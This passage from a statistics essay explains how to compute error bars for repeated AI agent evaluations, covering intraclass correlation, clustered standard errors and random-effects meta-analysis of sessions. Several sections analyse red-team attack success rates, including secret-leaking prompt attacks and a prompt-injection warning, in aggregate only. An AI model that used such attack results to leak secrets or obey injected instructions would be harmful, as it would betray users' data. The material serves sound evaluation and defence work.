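In the invented data, the mean of pᵢ² is (30 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.093. The part between scenarios is 0.093 − 0.0225 = 0.0705, and the part within them is 0.15 − 0.093 = 0.0570. The share of the variance that lies between scenarios is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

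ICC = 0.0705/0.1275 = 0.553.

The ICC is also the correlation between two trials of the same scenario. If the agent failed a randomly chosen trial, the probability that it fails another trial of that scenario is 0.093/0.15, or 62%. If it passed, the probability that it fails another is 0.057/0.85, or 7%. The difference between these probabilities, 55 percentage points, is the ICC, which naive pooling assumes is zero.

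### Design effect and effective sample size

Now run each of n scenarios k times. Repetition averages out only the part within scenarios, so the variance of the overall rate is (between + within/k)/n. With nk independent trials it would be (between + within)/(nk). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect:

1 + (k − 1) × ICC.

For ten runs this is 1 + 9 × 0.553 = 5.98. The effective sample size is 1,000/5.98 = 167, which makes the 1,000 trials as informative about new scenarios as 167 independent ones. A single run provides 100, so the other nine add the equivalent of 67 trials.

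The standard error is 2.76 points for new scenarios and 0.75 for repeats of the same hundred, so the naive 1.13 is too small for one purpose and too large for the other. Three grids with the same total show how far apart the answers can be:

| Agent | ICC | Effective sample size | Standard error, new scenarios | Standard error, same scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every scenario 15% of the time | 0 | 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
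| Invented data | 0.553 | 167 | 2.76 | 0.75 |
| Always fails 15 scenarios, never the others | 1 | 100 | 3.57 | 0 |

In the invented data, a naive 95% interval would contain the rate for these hundred scenarios more than 99% of the time, but the rate for the wider population of scenarios only about 58% of the time. With a hundred runs, the 58% would drop to about 21%, because the naive interval keeps shrinking while the real uncertainty hardly changes. Miller therefore calls this standard error inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the right value as data accumulate.

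### Checking the split on coding runs

In the ten-run coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the totals varied less between runs than the binomial formula predicts, and the size of the gap gives an estimate of the ICC. Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 63.5% of 500 tasks, for which the formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.15 points between runs. The observed standard deviation was 1.1 points, so the variance was 26% of the predicted value. The other 74% would then be variance between tasks, giving an ICC of about 0.74.

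A variance computed from ten runs is uncertain by almost half, so one configuration gives only a rough estimate. Averaged over all 12 configurations, the observed variance was 49% of the binomial figure. Lasting differences between tasks therefore accounted for about half of the variance of a single attempt, close to the 55% in the invented data.

An evaluator who has the results for each scenario can estimate the variation between runs much more precisely than one who has only the run totals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation within questions prediction noise and variation between questions data noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the prediction noise estimate was about 500 times larger when it was calculated from the five totals than when it was calculated question by question. In the invented data, ten run totals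 give the standard deviation between runs to within about 24%, while the rows of the grid give it to within about 4%.

The row method assumes that nothing raises or lowers the scores of a whole run together. If an overloaded server or a changed grader does, the run totals will vary more than the row method predicts, so it is worth calculating the variation from both the rows and the totals.

Wang also criticizes the published error bars of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 terminal tasks, because they include only prediction noise. They omit data noise, which can be large with so few tasks. If an agent solved half of the tasks and the ICC were 0.5, data noise alone would give a standard error of √(0.125/89), or 3.7 points, no matter how many runs one averaged. Wang accepts prediction noise alone when only those particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

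### A published attack table

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether an agent would leak a secret when attacked. It ran one fixed attack from each of ten classes 20 times against Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the attacks succeeded in 75%, 70%, 45% and 5% of their trials, and the other six never succeeded. Overall, 39 of 200 trials succeeded (19.5%, with a published 95% interval of 14.6% to 25.5%).

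The pooled standard error is √(0.195 × 0.805/200), or 2.8 points. To estimate how much the average would change with other classes of attack, we can treat each class as one observation. The ten rates have a standard deviation of 31.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 31.2/√10, or 9.9 points. By this measure, the 200 trials give about the same precision as 16 independent ones.

The usual 95% interval for an average of ten values would then run from below zero to 42%. A success rate can't be negative, which suggests that ten such uneven values are too few for the formula. A simpler check is to leave out one class at a time. The average falls to 13.3% without the most successful class and rises to 21.7% without a class that never succeeded.

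For a repeat of the same ten attacks, the standard error is only 1.9 points. The published interval is therefore too wide for this question and too narrow for the other, like the naive interval for the invented data. Rahman and Kim warn that their intervals capture only the sampling of trials, and they call the pooled rates descriptive. In a test on GPT-4o, they reworded one attack five ways and ran each version ten times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions, so even a class of attack has no single success rate.

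An error bar that is too wide can also hide a real change. Rahman and Kim ran another set of eight attacks on GPT-4o twice with identical settings, and 51 of 160 trials succeeded in one run and 64 in the other. They call this a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in successes, and the rates differ by 8.1 points. This difference is 1.5 standard errors under the binomial formula, which is unremarkable.

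But in the run with 64 successes, five of the eight attacks worked either every time or never, so they should contribute almost no variation. If we count only the variance within attacks, the difference between the runs is about 2.7 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The calculation is rough because it estimates each attack's success rate from 20 trials, but it suggests that something other than the agent's ordinary randomness changed between the two runs.

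### How strongly repeated trials agree

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC by running agents 64 times on each question of two ability tests. GAIA contains general assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES contains questions that require information from several documents. With web search, the results were:

| Test | GPT-4o, success rate | GPT-4o, ICC | GPT-5, success rate | GPT-5, ICC |
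|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

At these values, ten trials of one task give as much information as 1.3 to 2.7 independent trials. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, with 50 questions and 3,200 trials, pooling the trials as if they were independent would give a margin of ±1.5 points. The published margin, evidently calculated with the question as the unit, is ±8.5 points.

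This paper's formula tends to overestimate the ICC when each task has only a few trials. It treats the variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks, but averages of a few trials also differ by chance. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two trials per task to 0.304 with 64. The correction is to subtract the variance within tasks, divided by the number of trials per task, from the variance of the task averages. Without it, two runs of the invented grid would give an ICC of about 0.63 instead of 0.55.

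A safer agent can have a lower ICC. An agent that fails every scenario 1% of the time has an ICC of 0, while one that always fails the same ten scenarios and passes the rest has an ICC of 1, even though the first is much safer. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as a sign of a dependable agent and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but this doesn't carry over well to safety. Whether a gain is real depends on the standard error of the difference, which the ICC helps to calculate but can't replace.

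Repeated grading has the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether an answer agreed with a reference solution, ten times for each item. On the easier of two item sets, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth from 1.81 down to 1.07 independent ones. Across all settings, treating the ten ratings as independent would typically understate the standard error by a factor of 2.7.

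They also fitted a statistical model that estimates a grader's error rates without human labels and assumes that the grader's repeated ratings are independent. The model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers did not contain the value computed from human labels in any of the 42 settings, and it always underestimated the total error. The graders often gave the same verdict all ten times, and the model counted this agreement as evidence of accuracy, but a grader that has misunderstood what counts as a hijacking can give the same wrong verdict every time.

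Zhang and Martinez replaced this with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability of a positive rating. Its intervals contained the right value in 19 of 21 settings on the easier items but only 12 of 21 on the harder ones. Most of the misses came from graders that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The model cannot represent such graders without human labels.

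### What counts as independent

Naive pooling treats repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. Ecologists call this error pseudo-replication, a term from a 1984 paper by Stuart Hurlbert. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) warns that tests of agents are prone to it. If four models each attempt the same three tasks, an evaluator may report a sample of 12, although attempts at the same task share its structure and tend to succeed or fail together.

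Corll faced this problem when testing a detector for attacks spread over many steps. Only three tasks were suitable for the main comparison, and running more models on them would have added attempts but no new tasks. With three attack tasks and six harmless cases, even perfect separation would give a p-value of 1/84, about 0.012, in a rank test. Corll recommends that every evaluation name its independent unit and calculate uncertainty from the number of those units.

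Scenarios may not be independent either, because evaluators often write many from one template, and an agent that falls for one version will probably fall for others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to this case. With a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25.

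Suppose the hundred invented scenarios came from ten templates with that correlation. The standard error for new templates would be 4.9 points after one run and 4.4 after ten, compared with 3.6 and 2.8 if the scenarios were independent. To calculate this, the evaluator needs to know which scenarios share a template, and a published percentage doesn't include that information.

### Error bars that allow for clusters

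Evaluators can keep the pooled rate and replace only its standard error. The cluster-robust standard error groups the trials by scenario before squaring anything:

SE = (1/N) × √(Σ over scenarios of (Σ over its trials of (y − p))²),

where y is the result of a trial, p is the pooled rate and N is the number of trials. Scenario 99 failed all ten times, so its deviations from 0.15 add up to 8.5, which gives 72 when squared. The naive formula squares each deviation separately and gets only 7.2. For scenario 63, with two failures, the clustered figure is 0.25 and the naive one 1.6, because its failures and passes largely cancel.

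When every scenario has the same number of trials, you can get practically the same standard error without estimating the ICC separately. You average each row of the grid, then divide the standard deviation of the hundred averages by √100. For grids like the invented one, this gives about 2.76 points on average.

Miller compared clustered and naive errors on real tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, where the same mathematics problems appear in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The ratio for a given test can't be worked out from the naive error alone.

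A bootstrap can also estimate the standard error of statistics that have no simple formula for it, such as the rate of at least one failure in five attempts. The evaluator draws a hundred scenarios from the grid with replacement, keeps all the trials of each, recalculates the rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates is the estimate. Drawing single trials instead of whole scenarios would again give the naive standard error of 1.13 points.

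These methods usually need at least about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Clustering by a hundred scenarios therefore meets the minimum, but clustering by ten templates or ten attack classes does not.

An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variance between clusters directly. In its simplest form, it assumes that results are equally correlated in every cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the model's standard error can differ from the cluster-robust one if, for instance, some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't. The paper suggests treating such a difference as a sign that the correlation varies between clusters.

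### Unequal numbers of runs

Naive pooling can also give the wrong failure rate if some scenarios have more trials than others. Suppose the engineer adds the warning about hidden instructions to the assistant's prompt, and it lowers the probability of failure in every scenario the agent can fail, from 0.2 to 0.15 in the 30 unreliable scenarios and from 0.9 to 0.8 in the ten dangerous ones.

The engineer runs both prompts ten times on everything, then runs the new prompt ten more times on the dangerous scenarios to get a closer look at them. If the results match the probabilities exactly, the failures are:

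| Scenarios | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 90 others | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |
| 10 dangerous | 90 of 100 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| All trials added up | 150 of 1,000 (15.0%) | 205 of 1,100 (18.6%) |
| Average of the scenario rates | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The new prompt is better in both groups but looks worse in the total because the extra runs doubled the weight of the dangerous scenarios for only one of the prompts. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Averaging the trials within each scenario, then averaging across scenarios, gives every scenario equal weight again.

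The weights can become unequal even if nobody plans extra runs. If half the trials of the dangerous scenarios crash under the old prompt and the engineer drops them, the pooled rate falls from 15% to 105/950, or 11%. An uneven split of runs between sessions can also distort the comparison. Suppose the old prompt has nine runs in the first invented session, where its rate is 15%, and one in the second, where it is 18%. The new prompt has one run in the first session and nine in the second. If the new prompt lowers the rate by 2 points in both sessions, its pooled rate is still higher, at 15.7% compared with 15.3% for the old prompt.

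### When adding up is good enough

Adding up the trials is harmless when every scenario has the same number of them and the evaluator reports only the rate. The naive error bar can also reasonably be defended for a fixed test set. The variance within scenarios cannot exceed p(1 − p), so the bar is never too small on average for a repeat of the same scenarios, as long as the trials vary independently and nothing shifts between sessions. A developer checking whether a regression suite stays below some limit can use it as a cautious margin. *GYROval* cites work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers chose the units, not only on whether results within a unit are correlated. If the hundred scenarios are the entire list of interest, the differences between them aren't a source of uncertainty.

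Pooling all runs can hide a real difference between two prompts tested on the same scenarios. In the example above, the true difference is 2.5 points. With ten runs of each prompt on every scenario, naive pooling gives this difference a standard error of 1.5 points. Calculating a clustered error for each prompt and combining the two as if they were independent gives 3.7 points, because this ignores the fact that both prompts face the same dangerous scenarios. Subtracting the two averages scenario by scenario removes most of the variation the prompts share and gives 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect the improvement.

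Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way and found that prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise that remained after pairing. Extra runs are therefore much more useful for comparing two agents than for estimating the rate of one. However, all of Wang's data came from tests of correctness. A safeguard that works against some kinds of attack but not others would leave more variation between scenarios.

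## Random-effects models for combining sessions

Clustering the trials by scenario corrects the error bar within one session, but it can't show how different the next session might be. Estimating that takes several sessions and a way to combine them. Suppose five sessions each run the invented evaluation ten times on the same 100 scenarios, with these attack success rates (ASRs):

12%, 14%, 15%, 16%, 18%.

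Each rate is an average of ten runs, so chance gives it a variance of 5.7/10 = 0.57 squared percentage points, or a standard error of 0.75 points. (The variance would really be a little higher in the sessions with more failures, but a common value keeps the arithmetic simple.)

### Sessions as studies

Medical researchers have a similar problem when several trials of one drug give different results. They combine the trials by meta-analysis. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, describes this as a two-stage process. The researcher first calculates one result and its standard error for each study, then takes a weighted average of the results.

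A random-effects meta-analysis of repeated evaluations treats each session as a study and its attack success rate (ASR) as the study's result. The standard error of each ASR is estimated from the variation between runs within the session. Sessions can differ in their machines, endpoints and graders, just as medical studies differ in their hospitals and patients. Meta-analysts call the resulting variation in the true results heterogeneity.

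Medical meta-analyses are an imperfect match because they usually combine comparisons, such as the risk with a drug against the risk with a placebo in the same trial. An ASR is a single rate, so a lenient grader or an overloaded server affects it directly. If every session tests two agents, the evaluator can combine the differences between their ASRs from the five sessions, which removes shifts that affect both agents equally. Ratios may vary even less between sessions, since Deeks and colleagues report that relative measures of risk are, on average, more consistent across medical studies than absolute ones.

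### One true rate or many

The common-effect model assumes that all sessions have the same true rate, μ:

y_j = μ + e_j.

Here y_j is the observed rate in session j and e_j is its sampling error, with variance v_j. The most precise average gives each session a weight of w_j = 1/v_j:

μ̂ = Σ w_j y_j / Σ w_j, with standard error 1/√(Σ w_j).

These are called inverse-variance weights. The five invented sessions have equal variances, so they get equal weights. Their average is 15%, with a standard error of √(0.57/5) = 0.34 points and a 95% interval from 14.3% to 15.7%.

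But the sessions at 12% and 18% are each four of their own standard errors from that average, which sampling error would almost never produce. The random-effects model therefore adds a term for the session:

y_j = μ + u_j + e_j.

In this model, μ is the average true rate over sessions like these, and it may not be the true rate of any one session. The term u_j is the amount by which the true rate in session j differs from μ, and it has variance τ². The weights become 1/(v_j + τ²), so the evaluator needs an estimate of τ².

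### Estimating the spread between sessions

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the common-effect average, each divided by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ w_j (y_j − μ̂)² = (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/0.57 = 35.1.

If all k sessions had the same true rate, Q would average k − 1, or 4, and would be 35.1 or higher less than one time in a million.

A small Q is much weaker evidence that sessions agree. If the true rates differed just as much but each session had only one run, with a variance of 5.7, Q would average about 7, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. For this reason, Deeks and colleagues advise researchers never to use this test to choose between the two models.

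The simplest estimate of τ² comes from a 1986 paper by DerSimonian and Laird. It takes the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value and rescales it:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ w_j − Σ w_j²/Σ w_j) = (35.1 − 4)/7.02 = 4.43.

If the result is negative, the estimate of τ² is zero. When sessions are equally precise, the formula subtracts the variance expected by chance from the variance of the observed rates. The five rates have a variance of 5.0, of which chance accounts for 0.57, so the estimate of τ² is 4.43. The estimated standard deviation of the true rates is therefore √4.43, or 2.1 points.

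Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates τ² as the value that makes the observed spread most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood would give 3.43, because it divides the sum of squares, 20, by the number of sessions, five. REML divides by four because the average was calculated from the same five numbers, and this gives 4.43 again.

The DerSimonian–Laird and REML estimates of τ² can differ when sessions have unequal precision. *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* (Veroniki and McKenzie, 2024) gives the example of a review of acupuncture for period pain, where DerSimonian–Laird gives 1.43 and REML gives 2.82. The 95% interval for τ² runs from 0.8 to 19.5, so the shortage of data matters more here than the choice of estimator. REML is now the default in RevMan, Cochrane's software, because it did better in simulations.

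### An interval for the average rate

With τ² at 4.43, each session has a total variance of 5.0, and the average has a standard error of √(5.0/5) = 1 point. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives an interval from 13.0% to 17.0%. The interval is still too narrow because it treats τ² as known, when it is estimated from only five numbers.

The Hartung–Knapp interval corrects for this in two ways. First, it multiplies the squared standard error by

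q = Σ w_j (y_j − μ̂)² / (k − 1),

using the random-effects weights, so the observed scatter of the sessions sets the width. Second, it replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five sessions. In the example q is exactly 1:

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.34 | 1.96 | 14.3–15.7% |
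| Random effects, normal distribution | 1.00 | 1.96 | 13.0–17.0% |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 1.00 | 2.78 | 12.2–17.8% |

van Aert and Jackson (2019), in *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, show that the method is equivalent to a weighted regression with nothing in it but an intercept. If the sessions are equally precise, it reduces to the textbook interval for the mean of five numbers, and τ² cancels out. A reader could then calculate it from five published percentages without knowing how many runs each session had.

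IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested both random-effects intervals on simulated medical trials of a treatment with no average effect. A correct 95% interval should exclude zero 5% of the time. When true effects varied between trials, the normal and Hartung–Knapp (HK) intervals excluded zero this often:

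| Number of trials | Normal, equal sizes | Normal, one trial ten times larger | HK, equal sizes | HK, one trial ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9–17.5% | 13.7–22.1% | 4.7–5.6% | 7.1–10.7% |
| 5 | 5.7–12.7% | 11.6–14.5% | 4.7–5.5% | 5.3–9.9% |
| 10 | 5.6–8.8% | 8.5–10.0% | 4.8–5.6% | 5.3–8.8% |
| 20 | 5.6–6.6% | 6.9–7.8% | 4.6–5.3% | 4.9–7.2% |

The ranges cover different amounts of heterogeneity and different trial sizes. IntHout and colleagues also reanalysed 689 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. Of the 315 that were statistically significant with the normal interval, 79 (25%) were no longer significant with Hartung–Knapp.

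Evaluators can give every session the same number of runs, and the Hartung–Knapp method works almost perfectly when sessions are equal in size. Medical reviewers usually can't arrange this because they have to take the trials that other people ran, whatever their size.

The Hartung–Knapp method can still produce an interval that is too narrow if the sessions agree unusually closely. Suppose the five rates were 14.5%, 14.8%, 15.0%, 15.2% and 15.5%. Even if the sessions had identical true rates, sampling error would produce a spread this small only about 9% of the time. The interval would run from 14.5% to 15.5%, which is narrower than the common-effect interval, even though the random-effects model allows for more uncertainty.

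Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend a modified version, especially for combining a few studies of unequal precision. This version replaces q with 1 whenever q is below 1, which would widen the interval here to 14.1–15.9%.

### Sessions of unequal size

Suppose the session at 18% had only one run, making its variance 5.7 instead of 0.57. Under the common-effect model, it gets 2.4% of the weight, the same as if all 41 runs were pooled, and the average falls to 14.3%. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² is now 2.51 (REML gives 2.60). Under the random-effects model, the small session gets 8.6% of the weight and the average is 14.6%.

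The shift happens because extra runs reduce only the sampling error. Ten runs estimate a session's true rate more precisely than one run does, but the session is still one example of how sessions differ. If τ² is much larger than the sampling variances, all sessions get nearly equal weight.

This is a drawback if small sessions differ systematically from large ones. Deeks and colleagues warn that small medical studies can be more biased, and that random effects then make the average more biased. In an evaluation, a session might be small because the endpoint kept failing and the evaluator stopped after one run. The same fault may also have changed the ASR, and the random-effects average gives that session over three times as much weight. It is worth calculating the average with and without such a session.

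Weights based on estimated variances also favour sessions with low failure rates. By the binomial formula, a 12% rate has a smaller variance than an 18% rate from the same number of trials. If the five invented sessions each had 1,000 independent trials, this would lower the common-effect average from 15% to 14.8%. The distortion grows as rates approach zero, and a session with no failures would have an estimated variance of zero and infinite weight.

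### A model of every trial

The calculations so far reduce each session to one rate. A mixed logistic model uses every trial and has separate terms for scenarios and sessions:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α + a_i + b_j.

p_ij is the probability that the agent fails scenario i in session j. The left side is the log-odds of failure, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. The intercept α is a fixed number. The term a_i shifts the log-odds for scenario i in every session, and b_j shifts them for every scenario in session j. Both terms come from normal distributions centred on zero, and fitting the model estimates the variance of each.

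A random-effects model can handle unequal numbers of runs and missing trials without hand-calculated weights. It can also distinguish an unusually bad session from one that happened to contain more of the dangerous scenarios.

To get the ASR, the evaluator has to calculate the probability for each scenario and then average. Converting α directly into a probability gives the failure rate for a typical scenario, which can differ greatly from the ASR. For example, if the agent fails nine scenarios 1% of the time and a tenth 90% of the time, the ASR is 9.9%, but averaging the log-odds and converting the result gives only 2%.

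The equation also assumes that a session shifts the log-odds of every scenario by the same amount. In the second invented session, the failure probability of the unreliable scenarios rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a shift of 0.54 in log-odds. The same shift would raise the dangerous scenarios from 0.90 to 0.94, but they stayed at 0.90. Adding a term for each combination of scenario and session would let the shift differ between scenarios. A normal distribution also can't fit a grid in which 60 scenarios never fail, because their log-odds are minus infinity, so the model would give them small positive failure probabilities.

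### What changed for NIST

In its February 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST applied random-effects models to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather than safety.

The three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but intervals of different widths. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the simple average of scores on GPQA-Diamond had the widest intervals for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Averaging several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions, but fitting the model provides some ways to check those assumptions.

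The mixed model also showed differences that the averages did not. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their scores varied more from question to question. Similarly, two agents could have the same average score on a safety test even if one nearly always fails a few scenarios and the other occasionally fails many.

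NIST's model splits the variance into between-question and within-question parts. It has no separate part for sessions, so we can't use it to tell whether the same scores would hold on another day or at another laboratory.

### What changed in HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting similar models by Bayesian methods. The evaluator states in advance which values of each unknown are plausible (the prior distribution), and the software updates this with the data. The models partially pool their estimates, moving each group's result towards the average of the groups.

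In the five invented sessions, τ² makes up 4.43 of the total variance of 5.0, or 89%. Partial pooling therefore keeps 89% of the 3-point distance between the session at 18% and the average, which gives a best estimate of 17.7% for that session. With one run instead of ten and the same τ², it would keep only 44% of the distance, and the estimate would be 16.3%.

In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions, where it scored 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it scored 84%. Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model gave an overall score of roughly two thirds, midway between the two domain scores.

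This large change comes from giving each domain equal weight, which a plain average of the two percentages would also do. The model also estimates uncertainty, but with two domains that estimate depends heavily on the prior. The prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the two observed scores are 1.8 apart, so the estimated spread has to be a compromise between the prior and the data.

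The hierarchical model changed the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the same benchmarks much less. Both the model and conventional t-tests found that GPT-4o was better on one coding benchmark and one reading benchmark. Partial pooling has little effect on estimates based on thousands of answers.

The third example is closest to a repeated agent evaluation. Four models attempted 165 tasks from the assistant benchmark GAIA, with about ten attempts per task at each setting and 11,650 attempts in total. Most tasks were either solved every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues compared a binomial model, in which each task was equally hard for every AI model, with a beta-binomial model, in which every combination of task, AI model and reasoning effort had its own probability of success.

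The beta-binomial model fitted better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent evaluations. The result suggests that the differences in difficulty between tasks vary from agent to agent. This is a reason to include the term for combinations of scenario and session when modeling safety tests, since a change of grader or memory limit may affect only some scenarios.

The framework's equivalence rule could mislead a safety evaluator. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one agent fails 150 of 1,000 independent trials and another fails 3 of 20. The second agent's interval runs from about 5% to 36% and contains the first agent's interval, mostly because the second agent had only 20 trials. But the second agent could easily fail twice as often as the first. A better test would check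 whether the interval for the difference between their failure rates excludes every difference large enough to matter.

HiBayES can include a term for runs at different times, but none of the three examples includes one. Like NIST's study, the examples show that the statistical tools work on AI evaluations, but they don't show how much sessions differ.

### Are sessions a sample of anything?

A critic can reasonably ask what population μ and τ² describe, because five sessions at one laboratory are not a random sample of all possible sessions.

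The random-effects model requires the sessions to be exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect a higher rate in one session than in another. The sessions don't strictly have to be a random draw. Deeks and colleagues describe the distribution of true results as a way to represent ignorance about why studies differ. An evaluator who doesn't know why Tuesday's rate was higher than Monday's can treat the difference as random in this sense.

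Sessions are not exchangeable when the evaluator knows of a relevant difference between them. If the session at 18% used a different grader, the model should include the grader as a separate, known factor. The order of the sessions can also matter. If the five rates came in the order 12%, 14%, 15%, 16%, 18%, they rose by about 1.4 points per session, and extending that trend predicts about 19% for the next session. If the sessions were exchangeable, the probability that all five rates would come in increasing order is 1 in 120. Q, τ² and all the intervals are the same in any order, so they can't reveal such a trend.

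Exchangeability also limits the conclusion to sessions like those tested. Five sessions run on one laboratory's machines in one week give an estimate of τ² only for that laboratory and week. Results from a regulator's laboratory, with different machines and a different grader, may differ from these by much more than the five sessions differ from each other.

Some critics would go further and use the common-effect model for sessions with the same configuration. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, allow this in medicine for true replications, such as several hospitals running one trial with an identical protocol and the same source of patients. They argue that the choice should depend on whether the studies plausibly share one true result. This is usually plausible for runs within a session but doubtful across sessions, because memory limits, grader updates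 and unexplained drift have all changed scores while the model and tasks stayed the same.

Even when the sessions differ, the common-effect interval of 14.3% to 15.7% is correct for the average true rate in these five sessions alone, because the weights are equal. The Hartung–Knapp interval indicates what to expect from similar sessions.

Neither interval corrects a bias that all the sessions share. The random-effects average is right only if the sessions' errors cancel out, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely in medicine. In safety tests, a crash counted as a safe result always lowers the ASR, so averaging more sessions with crashes won't remove the error.

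### Too few sessions

Three to five sessions are too few to estimate τ² precisely. For the five invented sessions, the 95% interval for τ runs from 1.1 to 6.4 points. With three sessions and the same observed variance of 5.0, the interval would run from 0.9 to 14 points. An estimate of zero is no more reliable. Röver and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of three genetic studies in which every method estimated τ² as zero, even though the data were compatible with real differences accounting for 90% of the variation.

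Hartung–Knapp partly addresses this objection, because its larger multiplier accounts for a poor estimate of τ², but it can give a very wide interval. With only the first two invented sessions, at 15% and 18%, the average is 16.5% and the multiplier is 12.7. The resulting interval, from below zero to 36%, is too wide to be useful. The normal interval, from 13.6% to 19.4%, is probably too narrow. Deeks and colleagues advise reporting both when there are only two or three studies. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, recommend always checking the modified method's results against conventional ones.

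Röver and colleagues suggest using outside evidence about τ² to set a Bayesian prior. If an institute had tested many similar agents in several sessions each and found that τ was usually about 2 points, it could justify an interval of about 13.5% to 19.5% from the two sessions. But most published repeats of agent tests come from a single session, so evaluators have little evidence for choosing such a prior. A prior chosen for convenience may determine the answer, as in the HiBayES example with two domains.

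A large number of trials doesn't make up for a small number of groups. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed model to analyse 22,500 simulated attacks on five language models. The attacking model was given 45 versions of its instructions, all revised from five original texts. One finding is that instructions with examples of harm led to more successful attacks. But whether an instruction contains examples depends largely on which original it came from, so that finding rests on a comparison of about five texts, and more attacks with the same texts wouldn't make it much firmer.

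### The same scenarios in every session

Standard meta-analysis assumes that the errors of different studies are independent. If five sessions use the same 100 scenarios, and those scenarios happen to include too many dangerous ones, all five rates will be too high.

This doesn't matter for a question about the same scenarios in a new session, because the only errors left are the random differences between runs, which are independent. But the evaluator must use the matching variance for each session. The three standard errors from the earlier calculations lead to very different conclusions about the same five rates:

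| Error assumed within a session | Variance | Q | τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same scenarios | 0.57 | 35.1 | 4.43 |
| Naive pooling of 1,000 trials | 1.28 | 15.7 | 3.73 |
| New scenarios | 7.62 | 2.6 | 0 |

The last row uses the clustered standard error of 2.76 points, which is correct for a single session if the question is about new scenarios. Using it here hides the differences between sessions because it includes the variation from sampling these 100 scenarios. Every session uses the same scenarios, so that variation can't make their rates differ. An evaluator who enters clustered standard errors into meta-analysis software would wrongly conclude that the sessions agree.

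The same mistake makes the average look too precise as an estimate for new scenarios. The software would give it a standard error of √(7.62/5) = 1.2 points, as if the five sessions had drawn 500 different scenarios. The correct variance is the sum of the variance from the shared scenarios, 7.05, and the variance of the average over sessions, 1.0. This gives a standard error of √8.05 = 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about 9% to 21%.

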